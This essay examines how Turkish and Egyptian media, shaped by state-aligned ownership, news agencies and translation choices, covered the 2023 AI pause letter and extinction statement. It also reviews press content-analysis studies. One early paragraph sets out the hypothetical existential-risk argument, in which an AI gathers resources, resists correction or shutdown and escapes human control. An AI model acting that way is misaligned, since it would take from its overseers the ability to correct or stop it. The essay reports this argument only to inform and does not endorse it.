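# How Turkish and Egyptian media received Western warnings of human extinction from AI

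## The 2023 warnings and the media that received them

In the spring of 2023, researchers and company heads working on artificial intelligence (AI) issued two public warnings about the technology they were building. The March signatories called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems, and the May signatories named human extinction as a risk. American non-profit organisations published both texts in English first, so most people in Turkey and Egypt could learn of them only through news agencies, translators and local editors. In both countries, the state or owners close to it control most of the press and television. In November 2023 Turkey, but not Egypt, signed the Bletchley Declaration, an intergovernmental statement on the risks of the most capable AI models.

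Both warnings followed the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, a program from the American company OpenAI that answers questions in ordinary prose. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, in March 2023.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which soon became known as the pause letter, is dated 22 March. But *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), published by Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he and hundreds of others signed. The letter's one concrete demand was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the halt to be public and verifiable, with governments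 imposing it if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write common safety rules. For the longer term, the signatories asked for AI regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic material and legal liability for harm.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which followed the letter on 31 March, explained that the proposed pause would not affect most AI research or any products already on the market. A headline about the letter could easily omit that qualification.

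More than 1,000 people had signed the letter when it was released, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*; the total on the letter's page has since reached 31,810. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted the signatures of Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and the researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. The body of the letter does not contain the word "extinction". Its best-known passage is a series of questions about propaganda, jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and losing control of civilisation, and an editor could build a different story from each.

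The second text appeared on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a single sentence, the extinction statement. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers to whole societies. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories that day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook together, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The laboratory heads'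 signatures were the main difference from the March letter, which no executives of the major AI companies had supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

The signatories of the statement did not ask for a pause, a law or any particular policy. The aim stated in its preamble was to open up discussion of risks that people found difficult to raise. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

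### The argument and the first objections

Existential risk means the risk that humanity is wiped out or permanently loses control of its future. The usual argument for it, found in several books and papers cited in the pause letter's notes, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, runs roughly as follows. Developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line; they train it until its behaviour scores well, and the system may come to pursue something other than what they meant. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off, so a system that plans well would have a reason to gather resources and resist correction, even without any hatred of people. If it also outdid people at persuasion, hacking and science, they might be unable to stop it, and humanity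 could die out or survive without a say in its future. The signatories of the pause letter added that laboratories were racing to build systems that "not even their creators" could reliably control. The argument depends heavily on two disputed points: whether training really produces systems with stable goals of their own, and whether developers would notice in time. AI could also contribute to disaster without resisting human control, and the Center for AI Safety's eight categories of risk include chemical weapons that someone designs with AI.

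Critics in the West answered within hours. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote that "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to draw attention away from data theft, energy use, bias and the pollution of public information. Goudarzi, who quoted the remark, asked why companies that feared their product so much kept releasing it. Others suspected a commercial motive. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI was good marketing for a company head like Altman. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and wondered about a link to the companies' calls for regulation, since Facebook had earlier asked for rules and so gained a say in writing them. These are early forms of the hype charge, the claim that extinction warnings are exaggerated to serve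 those who issue them. The charge fits Altman better than Hinton, who had left Google that year to speak freely, and a warning that is profitable can still be true. The objection that such warnings distract from present harms is harder to dismiss, because public attention is limited. The Center for AI Safety had tried to meet it in the press release, which calls for action on present harms as well as future ones, and the pause letter's notes cite a paper by Bender. Neither satisfied critics who thought the order of priorities was wrong.

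### Turkey

Anadolu Agency, founded in 1920, is the main domestic supplier of news text in Turkey. It sells articles, photographs and video to other media, and publishes text in 13 languages. State Media Monitor's *Anadolu Agency* (2026), part of a research project that classifies state media around the world, lists the Treasury as holder of 47.75 per cent of the agency's shares. The agency itself holds most of the rest, and the Treasury has a legal right to the benefit of those too. The Constitutional Court found in 2020 that most of the agency's income came through the budget of the presidency's Directorate of Communications. In April 2026 its general manager, Serdar Karagöz, said that the agency had to be part of the communication strategy that the Directorate sets.

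The state broadcaster, TRT, is funded mainly by a levy on televisions, phones and computers, which brought in 83.6 per cent of its revenue in 2024, and the president controls appointments to its board. Where people have measured its coverage, they have found strong evidence of bias. State Media Monitor's *Turkish Radio and Television (TRT)* (2026) cites two opposition-nominated members of the broadcasting regulator who timed live election-rally coverage on the news channel TRT Haber in April 2023 and counted about 59 hours for the governing alliance and 43 minutes for its main rival.

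Private ownership has not produced much more variety. The Reuters Institute's *Turkey* (2026) names Demirören as the largest media company, with the newspaper Hürriyet and the channels Kanal D and CNN Türk. Another group, Turkuvaz, has ATV and A Haber. Both groups are considered state-aligned, meaning that their owners are close to the government. More recently, the state took over Can Holding, including Habertürk TV, Bloomberg HT and Show TV. Sözcü TV, Halk TV and a handful of newspapers and websites, such as Cumhuriyet, BirGün, T24 and Bianet, are not aligned with the government. They face fines, broadcast bans and court orders, and one of the best-known sites, Gazete Duvar, closed in 2025 for lack of readers and money. Television and the websites of national publishers reach the most people. Print had lost more than half of its 2015 weekly audience by the time Nic Newman of the same institute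 described the market.

The BBC, Germany's DW, Voice of America and Russia's Sputnik have also run Turkish-language services, whose journalists can work directly from their parent organisation's reporting. A Turkish court blocked the DW and Voice of America sites in 2022, after both declined to apply for Turkish licences. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an Istanbul judge blocked 232 articles in a single order, and Reporters Without Borders (RSF) counted Sputnik Türkiye among the outlets affected.

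Bianet's *Turkey falls to 163rd in RSF press freedom index* (2026) reports that Turkey ranks 163rd of 180 countries in RSF's 2026 press freedom index, down from 159th a year earlier. In 2023, the year of the warnings, it ranked 165th, and the Reuters Institute cited an estimate that the government controlled 90 per cent of national media.

The measurements of bias concern elections and Turkish politicians, so they may not apply to a story about GPT-4. The BBC's *Turkey media guide* (2023), last updated that August, lists the military, the Kurds and political Islam as the sensitive topics for journalists. A letter from American researchers concerns none of these, and an editor at a pro-government paper could print it without fear of a fine. If ownership made a difference, it more likely did so in coverage of Turkey's own AI projects, in which the state media later acquired a direct interest.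 TRT and Anadolu both helped to develop T3 AI, a Turkish language model that the defence firm Baykar also backed and whose trial version opened in July 2025.

### Egypt

State control is more complete in Egypt than in Turkey and runs through three organisations. State Media Monitor's *Egypt* estimates that together they hold the great majority of the most-watched channels and most-read titles. The National Media Authority runs state radio and television. The National Press Authority owns the old state newspapers, Al-Ahram, Al-Akhbar and Al-Gomhuria, and the Middle East News Agency, Egypt's counterpart to Anadolu. Under a 2018 law, the National Press Authority appoints and dismisses the papers' editors-in-chief, and the president picks its chairman. State Media Monitor's *National Press Authority (NPA)* (2026) records a broad reshuffle of editors in April 2024. Al-Ahram also publishes weeklies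 in English and French, so it can run a foreign story in three languages.

Youm7, a popular newspaper and website that is private only in appearance, belongs to United Media Services, which also owns the daily Al-Watan and the television networks ON, CBC, Al-Hayah and DMC. State Media Monitor's *Egyptian Media Group (EMG)* (2026) traces the group to an investment company, Eagle Capital, which independent reporters have linked to the General Intelligence Service. The group therefore controls many of the evening talk shows, which are unusually influential in Egypt. An RSF report, as summarised by The News International, described their hosts as shapers of public opinion and accused some of them of joining state campaigns against journalists. A host who departs from the official line can lose the programme, as Lamis El Hadidy did in July 2025. For a technology story, the format matters as much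 as the owner, since a host may talk about a foreign warning for ten minutes without leaving a text that anyone can check later.

The private dailies that matter most here are Al-Shorouk, founded by the publisher Ibrahim El-Moallem, and Al-Masry Al-Youm, founded by the businessman Salah Diab. RSF places both among Egypt's popular news sites. They can choose columnists more freely than Al-Ahram can, but they need the same licences and face the same laws.

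The authorities also try to keep some outlets from Egyptian readers entirely. By early 2018, the government had blocked about 500 websites, including the independent news site Mada Masr and the site of the Qatari broadcaster Al Jazeera, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Some journalists publish from abroad. Freedom House's *Egypt* mentions Zawia3, an Egyptian outlet in Brussels that the media regulator blocked in February 2025. The pressure rose again in late September 2026, when security forces arrested all six Egypt-based journalists of the fact-checking platform Matsadaash, according to CPJ's *Egypt / Middle East & North Africa* page. *Lina Attalah Fined 3 Million Pounds, Mada Masr Ordered to Shut Down* (Magdy, 2026) reports that on 27 October a Cairo court fined Mada Masr's editor, closed the site and confiscated its equipment; an appeal is pending.

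RSF ranks Egypt 169th of 180 in 2026, only six places below Turkey, but Turkey still has national television channels that openly oppose the government and Egypt has none.

### From an agency story to a headline

Wire copy is a news agency's text that other outlets print, shorten or translate. Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the Associated Press sell it by subscription, and few newspapers in Istanbul or Cairo could cover a statement from San Francisco without it. Wire stories usually begin with a press release. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's release for the extinction statement put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader who saw only that headline would already have a stronger claim than the one the scientists signed, because the statement compares the priority of the risks rather than their size.

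An agency reporter in London or Washington then turns the release into a few hundred words, with the news at the top, famous names next, and background and criticism lower down. Agencies order their stories this way so that a client can cut from the bottom, but those cuts can remove the criticism. The Los Angeles Times report of 30 May was the paper's own work but has the same structure, and cutting its last three paragraphs would remove Kantrowitz's and Merchant's doubts, the only objections to the warning.

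The text next reaches a foreign desk, where the process differs somewhat between the two countries. Reuters and AFP sell news in Arabic, so an editor in Cairo may receive the story already in the paper's language. An editor in Istanbul more often translates from English or takes a Turkish version from Anadolu. The pause letter's own page similarly offers an Arabic translation but no Turkish one.

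Translators have to make choices that the English leaves open. "Risk of extinction" does not specify who would die out, and Turkish and Arabic headlines normally add "humanity". In Turkish, "extinction" can be *yok olma*, which covers any kind of vanishing, or *soyunun tükenmesi*, the dying out of a species. Arabic has *inqirad* for the biological event and *fana'*, a word with a long religious history, for annihilation. In both languages, a small change can remove the uncertainty. Turkish *yok edebilir* means "could destroy", while *yok edecek* means "will destroy". In Arabic, the short particle *qad* before the verb is often the only sign of "may". Headlines have room for only eight or ten words, so "experts warn that" is a natural phrase to cut.

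Subscribers sometimes publish a news agency's report unchanged. Reuters' *Egypt's independent press fights to survive* (2026), a report on the Mada Masr case, went out from Giza on 10 November and appeared the next day on the Middle East news site Al-Monitor with the agency's dateline and photograph. Agencies can also send out reports without an editor. Anadolu's technology director said that on the night of Turkey's 2024 local elections, the agency sent subscribers about 4,000 ballot-box reports that no journalist had handled.

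Once an agency story appears in Turkish or Arabic, smaller sites copy it from one another, often without naming the agency. Twenty headlines about the end of humanity may therefore come from one reporter in London and one translator, and may not reflect the opinions of twenty newsrooms.

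## What studies of the press in both countries have counted since 2019

Content analysis can show how the Turkish and Egyptian press normally covered AI, which a single headline about human extinction cannot. Researchers collect a large set of articles by a fixed rule, sort them all into the same categories and count the results. Several have tried this on the press of the two countries, and most counted either topics or frames. A frame is the angle from which a report presents its subject, for example AI as a helper or AI as a replacement for people.

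In these studies, newspapers wrote about AI mainly as something useful, and often as something that a ministry, university or company had just begun to use. None of the Turkish or Egyptian studies examined here gives a figure for coverage of human extinction or of loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. The studies are therefore a fair guide to how the press generally covered AI when the 2023 warnings appeared, but they show little about how it treated the warnings.

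### Hürriyet and Sabah in 2019

The most detailed Turkish count covers 2019, well before ChatGPT. In *Framing Discourses in Turkish News Coverage Regarding Artificial Intelligence Technologies’ Prospects*, Sarısakaloğlu (2021) searched that year's online archives of two high-circulation dailies for *yapay zekâ* (artificial intelligence) and found 1,371 articles in Hürriyet and 592 in Sabah. (The paper gives the total as both 1,936 and 1,963; the second is the correct sum.) Sarısakaloğlu analyzed only the 209 articles that discussed the technology's possible benefits or dangers, 106 from Hürriyet and 103 from Sabah.

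Sarısakaloğlu derived the frames from the articles rather than from a preset list. The method follows the media scholar Robert Entman, who broke a frame into four parts: a definition of the problem, a cause or responsible actor, a moral judgement and a proposed remedy. Sarısakaloğlu read the articles and listed what appeared under each part. The items under "problem", for instance, include driverless vehicles, health care and economic consequences, and those under "actor" include Google, universities and the Ministry of Defence. Sarısakaloğlu then recorded which items each article contained and sorted the results into groups with a cluster analysis, a statistical procedure that repeatedly merges the most similar cases. The merging stopped when another step would have made the groups much less uniform. This left five groups, each named after its most frequent items.

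| Frame | Articles | Share of 209 | Positive or very positive | Negative or very negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as assistant or supporter | 56 | 26.8% | 72.1% | 6.2% |
| Economic benefit | 45 | 21.5% | 66.7% | 5.8% |
| Elimination of human error | 41 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 9.5% |
| Human replacement | 36 | 17.2% | 17.8% | 51.4% |
| Ethical concerns | 31 | 14.8% | 10.5% | 49.3% |

The three frames about benefits account for 142 of the 209 articles, or 68 per cent. Weighting the tone figures by the size of each frame gives totals for the whole sample of 48 per cent positive, 31 per cent neutral and 21 per cent negative. These totals are approximate because the tone percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of articles and seem to be shares of coded statements.

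The optimism may not be unique to Turkey, since other researchers have found American newspapers more positive than negative about AI too. The two papers also gave readers reasons to worry about AI in 2019, and these concerned jobs and personal data. Articles in the "human replacement" group listed cashiers, lawyers, journalists and child-minders among the people who might lose their work, and most often proposed laws as the remedy. Those in the "ethical concerns" group dealt with privacy, opaque systems and cybercrime, though Sarısakaloğlu notes that most of them named the problems without discussing them in detail.

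Neither extinction nor loss of control is among the nine kinds of problem that the paper lists. The list was drawn from the articles themselves, so a theme that filled many of them would probably have appeared. But the published list holds only the dominant items, so a rare theme could have been included under "ethical issues" or "social consequences". The end of humanity was therefore probably not a leading theme in Hürriyet or Sabah that year, though either newspaper may have mentioned it.

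The study has two serious weaknesses. One person did all the coding, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have sorted the articles in the same way. The other is the choice of papers. Sözcü, an opposition daily, sold about as many copies as the other two, but Sarısakaloğlu left it out because it had published fewer than 15 articles on AI in the whole year. Hürriyet and Sabah both belong to groups close to the government, and their frames were distributed almost identically. The figures therefore cannot show whether a paper's politics affected its view of AI. (That one of the country's best-selling newspapers had hardly noticed the subject in 2019 is perhaps as interesting as anything in the table.)

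### Turkish counts after ChatGPT

The later Turkish studies are either much smaller or narrower in subject. Çetin (2024), in *Dijital Gazetelerde Yer Alan Yapay Zekâ Haberlerine Yönelik Sosyolojik Bir Değerlendirme* ("A sociological evaluation of artificial intelligence news in digital newspapers"), searched Google's news results for *yapay zekâ* and took one top result a day from 1 to 15 March 2024, preferring stories about Turkey. Of the 15 items, six were favourable to AI, six were critical and three only gave technical information. Six of the 15 were about the economy. The paper refers to 15 newspapers, but its table lists 12 outlets, including Sabah, BBC News Türkçe, the left-wing daily Evrensel and the trade title BT Haber, which appears three times.

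An even split between approval and criticism looks like a change from 2019, but it is hard to give it much weight because Google's ranking favours sites that write for search engines, and 15 articles are too few to measure anything rare.

One of the 15 stories in the sample, however, was about extinction. On 13 March the regional news site Sonsöz reported on an American document under a headline that means "US report: AI could destroy humanity", which kept the document's "could". Even if the 15 had been drawn at random, one such story would be consistent with a true share anywhere from a fraction of one per cent to about 32 per cent.

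Çetin coded the story as "critical", and gave the same label to an article from The Economist about the end of the stock-market rally in AI, a report on blackmail with faked nude images, and a news item that the government would mention AI in its national security document for the first time. Another "critical" item was a column in Evrensel that accused AI companies of exaggerating how powerful their products are for profit. That accusation is close to the hype charge and nearly the opposite of a warning that the products could wipe out humanity. A study of how Turkish newspapers received the warnings would need to count the two separately.

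*Yapay Zeka-İşgücü Dinamiklerinin Sektörel Çerçevelenmesi* (2025) ("The sectoral framing of AI–workforce dynamics") has by far the largest Turkish sample, with 978 texts from 2020 to 2025 in six leading Turkish business publications, which the abstract does not name. It used thematic analysis, in which a researcher reads for recurring ideas and groups them, so the main results describe what dominated rather than give percentages. Coverage of AI grew dramatically over the period. The publications presented AI as a chance to transform whole industries, wrote more about the jobs it might create than about those it might destroy, and favoured the idea of people and machines working together. The study calls this attitude "embedded optimism", in which effects on workers appear as a natural part of business change and seldom as a separate problem.

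This sample has an advantage over Sarısakaloğlu's because it covers the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT and both warnings of 2023. Optimism was still the main finding, which suggests that the warnings did not change the general tone, at least in the business press. But business readers want news of investment and new products, and their newspapers would probably be among the last to change. The research question was also about the workforce, so an editor could have printed a long report on the extinction statement without affecting the result.

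Gencel Bek (2026) returned to Turkish newspapers in *Artificial Intelligence in the Press*, an eight-page research note for a book on generative AI. According to the abstract, the note presents findings on how the news represents AI and then makes recommendations. The abstract gives no sample size, dates or categories, so it has no figures to compare with those of the other studies.

### Egyptian newspapers and their columnists

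Egyptian media scholars have written a good deal about AI, but much of their work concerns how journalists use it. Arafat and Cooper (2025), in *Examining News Innovation Narratives, Practices and Institutional Logics*, studied how Egyptian newsrooms adopt generative AI. Saqr, in *The use of artificial intelligence techniques in Egyptian websites*, did fieldwork on the same subject at the news sites Youm7, Cairo 24 and Masrawy. Such research does not record what newsrooms tell their readers about the dangers of AI.

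*Egyptian Digital Newspapers' Dealing with The Fields of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdel-Hamid, 2022) is a partial exception, combining a content analysis with a survey of 125 Egyptian journalists. The content analysis covered 497 items from three Egyptian outlets: the online portals of Al-Ahram and Youm7, and Cairo 24. The study came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so these items show what AI coverage looked like just before the subject became famous.

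The coverage was largely about official and technical progress. Abdel-Hamid recorded 541 mentions of topics in the 497 items. Steps by institutions and states to apply AI had the most, with 79. The state's role in supporting technology had 64, and the activities of Egypt's university faculties of AI had 57. These three topics make up 37 per cent of the total. Health applications and new tools had 63 mentions each. "Fears about the development of AI techniques" had the fewest, with 13, or 2.4 per cent.

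Those 13 mentions are the nearest thing to a count of extinction talk in the Egyptian press, but the true number could be lower or higher. Some or all of them may concern jobs or faked videos, and stories about human extinction could also have been counted under "predicting the future", with 39 mentions, or under the advantages and drawbacks of AI, with 26. Even if every mention under these three headings had been about human extinction, which is very unlikely, the share would be 14 per cent.

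Of the 497 items, 304 were credited to an editor or correspondent, 66 to a news agency and 60 to another newspaper. The agency share, 13 per cent, probably understates how much of the text began with an agency, because some items credited to staff may be translated agency reports. Only four items were opinion articles, so the sample covers Egyptian news reporting on AI but almost none of the argument about it.

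Abdel-Hamid asked the 125 journalists in the survey what worried them about AI in their own profession. The most common fear was dull text without feeling (97 journalists), followed by invasion of privacy (86), the loss of journalists' jobs (77) and the loss of editorial standards (75). Seventy-four agreed that they feared losing control over what their outlets publish, but this was a worry about mistakes in print, not about machines that resist correction. The study appeared six months before Egyptian newsrooms had to decide how to handle a letter about losing control of civilisation.

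*The discourse of writers of newspaper articles Arabic*, a study from Al-Azhar University's media faculty in Cairo, examines columnists in two newspapers, Al-Shorouk from Egypt and Al-Khaleej from the United Arab Emirates. The published percentages combine the two newspapers, so readers cannot work out from them what the Egyptian columnists alone thought. The abstract does not give the number of columns or their dates, although the references run to 2024.

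The study's full title refers to AI risks and "modern generation warfare", a phrase for conflict by propaganda, cyberattack and similar means instead of armies. Among the negative effects that the columnists attributed to AI-supported applications in security media, the leading one concerned their own trade, the loss of jobs among media staff, at 32.05 per cent. Hacking and privacy violations followed at 24.33 per cent. The abstract mentions no extinction category, though the remaining 44 per cent or so could include a column or two about human extinction.

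### What a fuller count looks like

Spain provides a useful comparison because researchers there counted mentions of AI risk in the press during the year of the extinction warnings. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, collected 2,705 texts that mentioned AI from six Spanish news outlets between December 2022 and November 2023. They searched these for the word *riesgo* (risk) and removed unrelated uses, such as in the Spanish term for venture capital. They kept 547 statements that made clear who or what was in danger, and sorted them by what was at risk.

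"Civilisation and humanity" was the subject of 152 statements, or 27.7 per cent, more than any other category. Another 145 were about individuals, 98 about the economy and five about the environment. Statements about civilisation and humanity numbered 25 in April, 31 in May and 42 in November, the month of the summit that produced the Bletchley Declaration. Journalists and media outlets were the most frequent speakers, followed by governments and regulators, then companies, with academics some way behind.

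The 27.7 per cent is a share of risk statements, not of all Spanish AI coverage. If each of the 152 statements had been in a separate article, they would have appeared in 5.6 per cent of the 2,705 texts, and the true figure must be lower if some articles contained several. The category also includes autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns, so the share for extinction alone was smaller still. However, the search missed articles that used "danger" or "threat" instead of "risk", so the count may be too low. The Spanish evidence suggests that a reader in 2023 could easily have thought extinction was everywhere in AI coverage, when perhaps one AI article in twenty raised any risk of this kind.

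The study has faults of its own. García-Orosa and colleagues chose the six outlets by judgement. For El Confidencial, they report 111 passages with the word "risk" and 282 with "risk" in connection with AI, which is impossible because the first count should include the second. They also link the rise in May to the extinction statement, but the statement came out on 30 May and can have influenced only the last two days of the month. Something earlier must explain most of the increase, perhaps Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. They quote several articles whose writers or sources accuse companies of spreading fear of extinction to distract lawmakers, but they do not count them, so even this study does not show how common that accusation is.

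We can't assume that the Spanish shares hold for the Turkish or Egyptian press either. *Rethinking the relation between media and their audience* (González Arias and López García, 2024) compared 290 texts from January 2024 in four newspapers, one each from Belgium, France, Portugal and Spain. The risks in the news differed significantly from paper to paper, which González Arias and López García attribute to national context. If four neighbouring countries in western Europe differ, Turkey and Egypt may well differ more.

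### What nobody has counted

In the samples from both countries, most AI coverage was about uses and benefits, and the worries that writers did express were mainly about work, privacy and misuse. An article on human extinction was therefore probably not typical of the same newspaper's AI coverage. None of these studies has a separate count for the spring of 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement were news, so they don't show how unusual such an article was in those months.

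No study examined here applied one set of categories to both Turkish and Egyptian newspapers, so there is no basis for saying that one country's press was more frightened or more dismissive than the other's. Sarısakaloğlu's 68 per cent and Abdel-Hamid's 2.4 per cent cannot be compared, because the first is the share of articles that used benefit frames and the second is the share of topic mentions that concerned fears. Coverage before and after the warnings cannot be reliably compared either, since the 2019 sample and Çetin's 15 articles differ in outlets, selection and coding. Any of these differences could produce the apparent shift from optimism to balance.

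None of the studies measures the effect of ownership either. The Turkish study that might have tested it ended up without Sözcü, and none of the Egyptian samples includes Mada Masr or any other outlet that the authorities have blocked. The studies also don't count how many articles on the warnings were wire copy and how many were a newspaper's own work.

Counting the coverage to answer these questions would not be especially difficult. Researchers could collect every article on AI published between March and June 2023 in a few state-aligned and opposition papers in each country. Two people would code each article independently, with separate categories for extinction, loss of control and the claim that the warnings are hype. Identical agency stories would be counted both as a single text and by the number of times they were printed. Television would be harder to count, and none of the studies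 that name their outlets includes a broadcast programme.

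## March to June 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement in translation

Nobody has counted the coverage from spring 2023, so the evidence for how the warnings first reached Turkish and Egyptian readers is a few individual reports. Five are from Turkish outlets, one about the pause letter and four about the extinction statement. Four of the five credit a news agency, and the other closely follows an American radio report without naming it. None quotes a Turkish expert. All five are in English, although two read like translations from Turkish, so they are only indirect evidence of what readers of Hürriyet or Sözcü would have seen.

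There is even less evidence from Egypt. A few searches found no Egyptian report from March to June 2023 that would still open, and the Arabic example below comes from an Algerian newspaper. The Egyptian press may still have covered the warnings, because a search for a news agency's name would miss any translated report that a newspaper credited to its own staff.

### The pause letter, 29 March

Daily Sabah published *Risk to society* (2023) online at 1:52 p.m. Istanbul time on 29 March, the day the letter became news worldwide. The paper is the English-language daily of Turkuvaz, the state-aligned group that also owns Sabah. It ran the report, which has a Paris dateline and credits AFP, in its Life section.

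The report summarised the letter fairly completely, including the six-month halt and the call for governments to impose it if necessary, but its headline mentioned only a "halt in giant AI experiments". The report also gave reasons for doubt about Elon Musk, who had invested early in OpenAI, funded the institute behind the letter and ran a car company with its own AI systems.

The last paragraph is about the author Cory Doctorow, who had compared the AI industry to a "pump and dump" scheme, in which people talk up a share to sell it. Doctorow thought that both the promise and the threat of AI were "massively overhyped". A pro-government Turkish newspaper thus printed this criticism on the same day as the news of the letter, but it came from the foreign copy rather than from a Turkish writer.

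The credit to AFP is probably incomplete. Daily Sabah's first sentence shares the words "Elon Musk and a group of artificial intelligence experts and industry executives" with a Reuters report that the news site Our Today published as *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’* (2023). Both openings also call GPT-4 "newly launched" and cite "potential risks to society". Daily Sabah adds an awkwardly joined clause about allowing time to make sure the systems are safe. Someone at the paper seems to have merged the openings of two agency reports and credited only one agency. The page also ends with a notice that the views are the author's alone, which newspapers normally attach to opinion columns.

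### Hinton leaves Google, early May

DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported Hinton's resignation on 2 May. He had told the New York Times that scientists should not expand AI further until they were sure they could control it, and warned that it could produce convincing hoaxes. Turkey had blocked DW's site in 2022. No May 2023 report of Hinton's departure turned up in Turkish or Egyptian media, though it would be surprising if none existed.

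By the end of May, reports on the extinction statement mentioned Hinton's departure from Google as a detail that helped explain why his signature mattered. *Experts warned*, an undated article on the English edition of the Turkish technology site ShiftDelete, introduces Hinton as the "father of AI" who had recently left Google. The usual English nickname is "godfather". Turkish *baba* can mean either (it is also the Turkish title of the film *The Godfather*), so a translator going back into English has to choose. "Father" gives the warning a little more authority because it makes Hinton sound like the inventor of the whole field, although he became famous for his work on neural networks. The state broadcaster still used the phrase three years later, in TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın babası Geoffrey Hinton* ("Geoffrey Hinton, the father of AI"). Arabic has a closer equivalent to "godfather" in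 *al-ab al-ruhi* ("spiritual father"), which the Algerian daily Echaab (2023) used to call Hinton the spiritual father of AI.

A later interview shows how such stories usually reach Turkish readers. Hinton spoke to The Guardian in autumn 2026, and on 4 November a journalist in Ankara reported the interview in Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton* ("Nobel Prize-winning scientist Hinton"). The agency's headline quoted Hinton's view that it might have been better if nobody had ever developed AI. The next morning Habertürk ran the same story as *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanının yapay zeka pişmanlığı* ("The Nobel-winning scientist's AI regret", 2026). "Regret" is a stronger and more personal claim than the quotation supports. The New York Times interview of 2023 may well have reached Turkish readers by a similar route.

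### One Associated Press story, two versions

The Associated Press released at least two versions of its report on the extinction statement. The American site TribLIVE published the short one on 30 May as *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023). Its six paragraphs give the statement, name Altman and Hinton, and describe the general worry about AI, the earlier pause letter and governments' efforts to write rules, but they include no critics.

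A longer version followed, with "high-level executives at Microsoft and Google" added to the first sentence. Daily Sabah's *Equal risk to nuclear war* (2023) used this version on 1 June at 11:36 a.m. American outlets also published it, including Cheddar and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (*AI raises risk of extinction, experts say*).

Daily Sabah changed the top of the story most. The agency's 26-word opening sentence reports a new warning about the perils AI poses to humankind. Daily Sabah's 61-word version adds "experts and professors" to the list of people, puts the phrase "risk of extinction from AI" in quotation marks, and ends with a new claim that the signatories had urged policymakers to "equate" the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The headline goes further and calls AI an "equal risk to nuclear war". The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* compares only the priority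 of the risks, so a person could sign it while thinking nuclear war far more likely.

The three paragraphs after the opening follow the agency almost word for word. The rest runs to 18 paragraphs, which is long for a foreign science story, and contains most of what a reader would need to judge the warning. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, explained that the statement was short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could all sign it. The article contrasts the statement with the pause letter, which the leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to support. In the tenth paragraph, unnamed critics complained that dire warnings from AI makers hype their products and distract from regulating present problems. Hendrycks replied that society could deal with both, and that nobody was blaming GPT-4 or ChatGPT as they were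 then. The article ends with David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, who said that an AI system would not have to be self-aware to threaten humanity, and that the most controversial danger was extinction through systems that "get out of control".

The most alarming part of the article was written in Istanbul, while the doubts and explanations came from the agency. A newspaper that took the short version would have quoted no critics even if it printed every word. When a Turkish or Egyptian report of 30 May contains no objections, that may be because of when the desk picked up the story rather than an editor's opinion of it.

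Daily Sabah added no Turkish sources. Everyone quoted works in the United States or Britain, the photograph shows Altman in London, and the article doesn't discuss what Turkey might do. The newspaper filed it under Science, in its Life section with Fashion and Food, although it has a Tech page under Business.

### Anadolu's report and its copies

Anadolu also published its own report, *Industry leaders warn artificial intelligence poses 'extinction' threat* (Hernandez, 2023), which its Washington correspondent Michael Hernandez wrote in English on 30 May. The Turkish news site Timeturk carried the text with a time stamp of 18:24 that day. Timeturk kept the byline, the dateline and the agency's initials, along with errors such as "Reinforced Learning" for reinforcement learning and a missing space in the name of an American bill. An editor would probably have corrected these errors, so Timeturk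 seems to have run the text unedited, though a cut at the end would not be detectable.

Hernandez's report covered the same sentence as the Associated Press but added different material. It moved from the statement to a bill that members of the US Congress had introduced in April to keep AI from deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons. It then discussed worries about jobs and propaganda, and ended with a long passage on OpenAI, whose leaders had proposed an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful systems.

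The bill is relevant, but its placement could mislead readers. The signatories mentioned nuclear war only as another danger that deserves priority. A reader who went straight from that comparison to a bill about missile launches might easily conclude that the signatories feared extinction from a nuclear war started by a computer.

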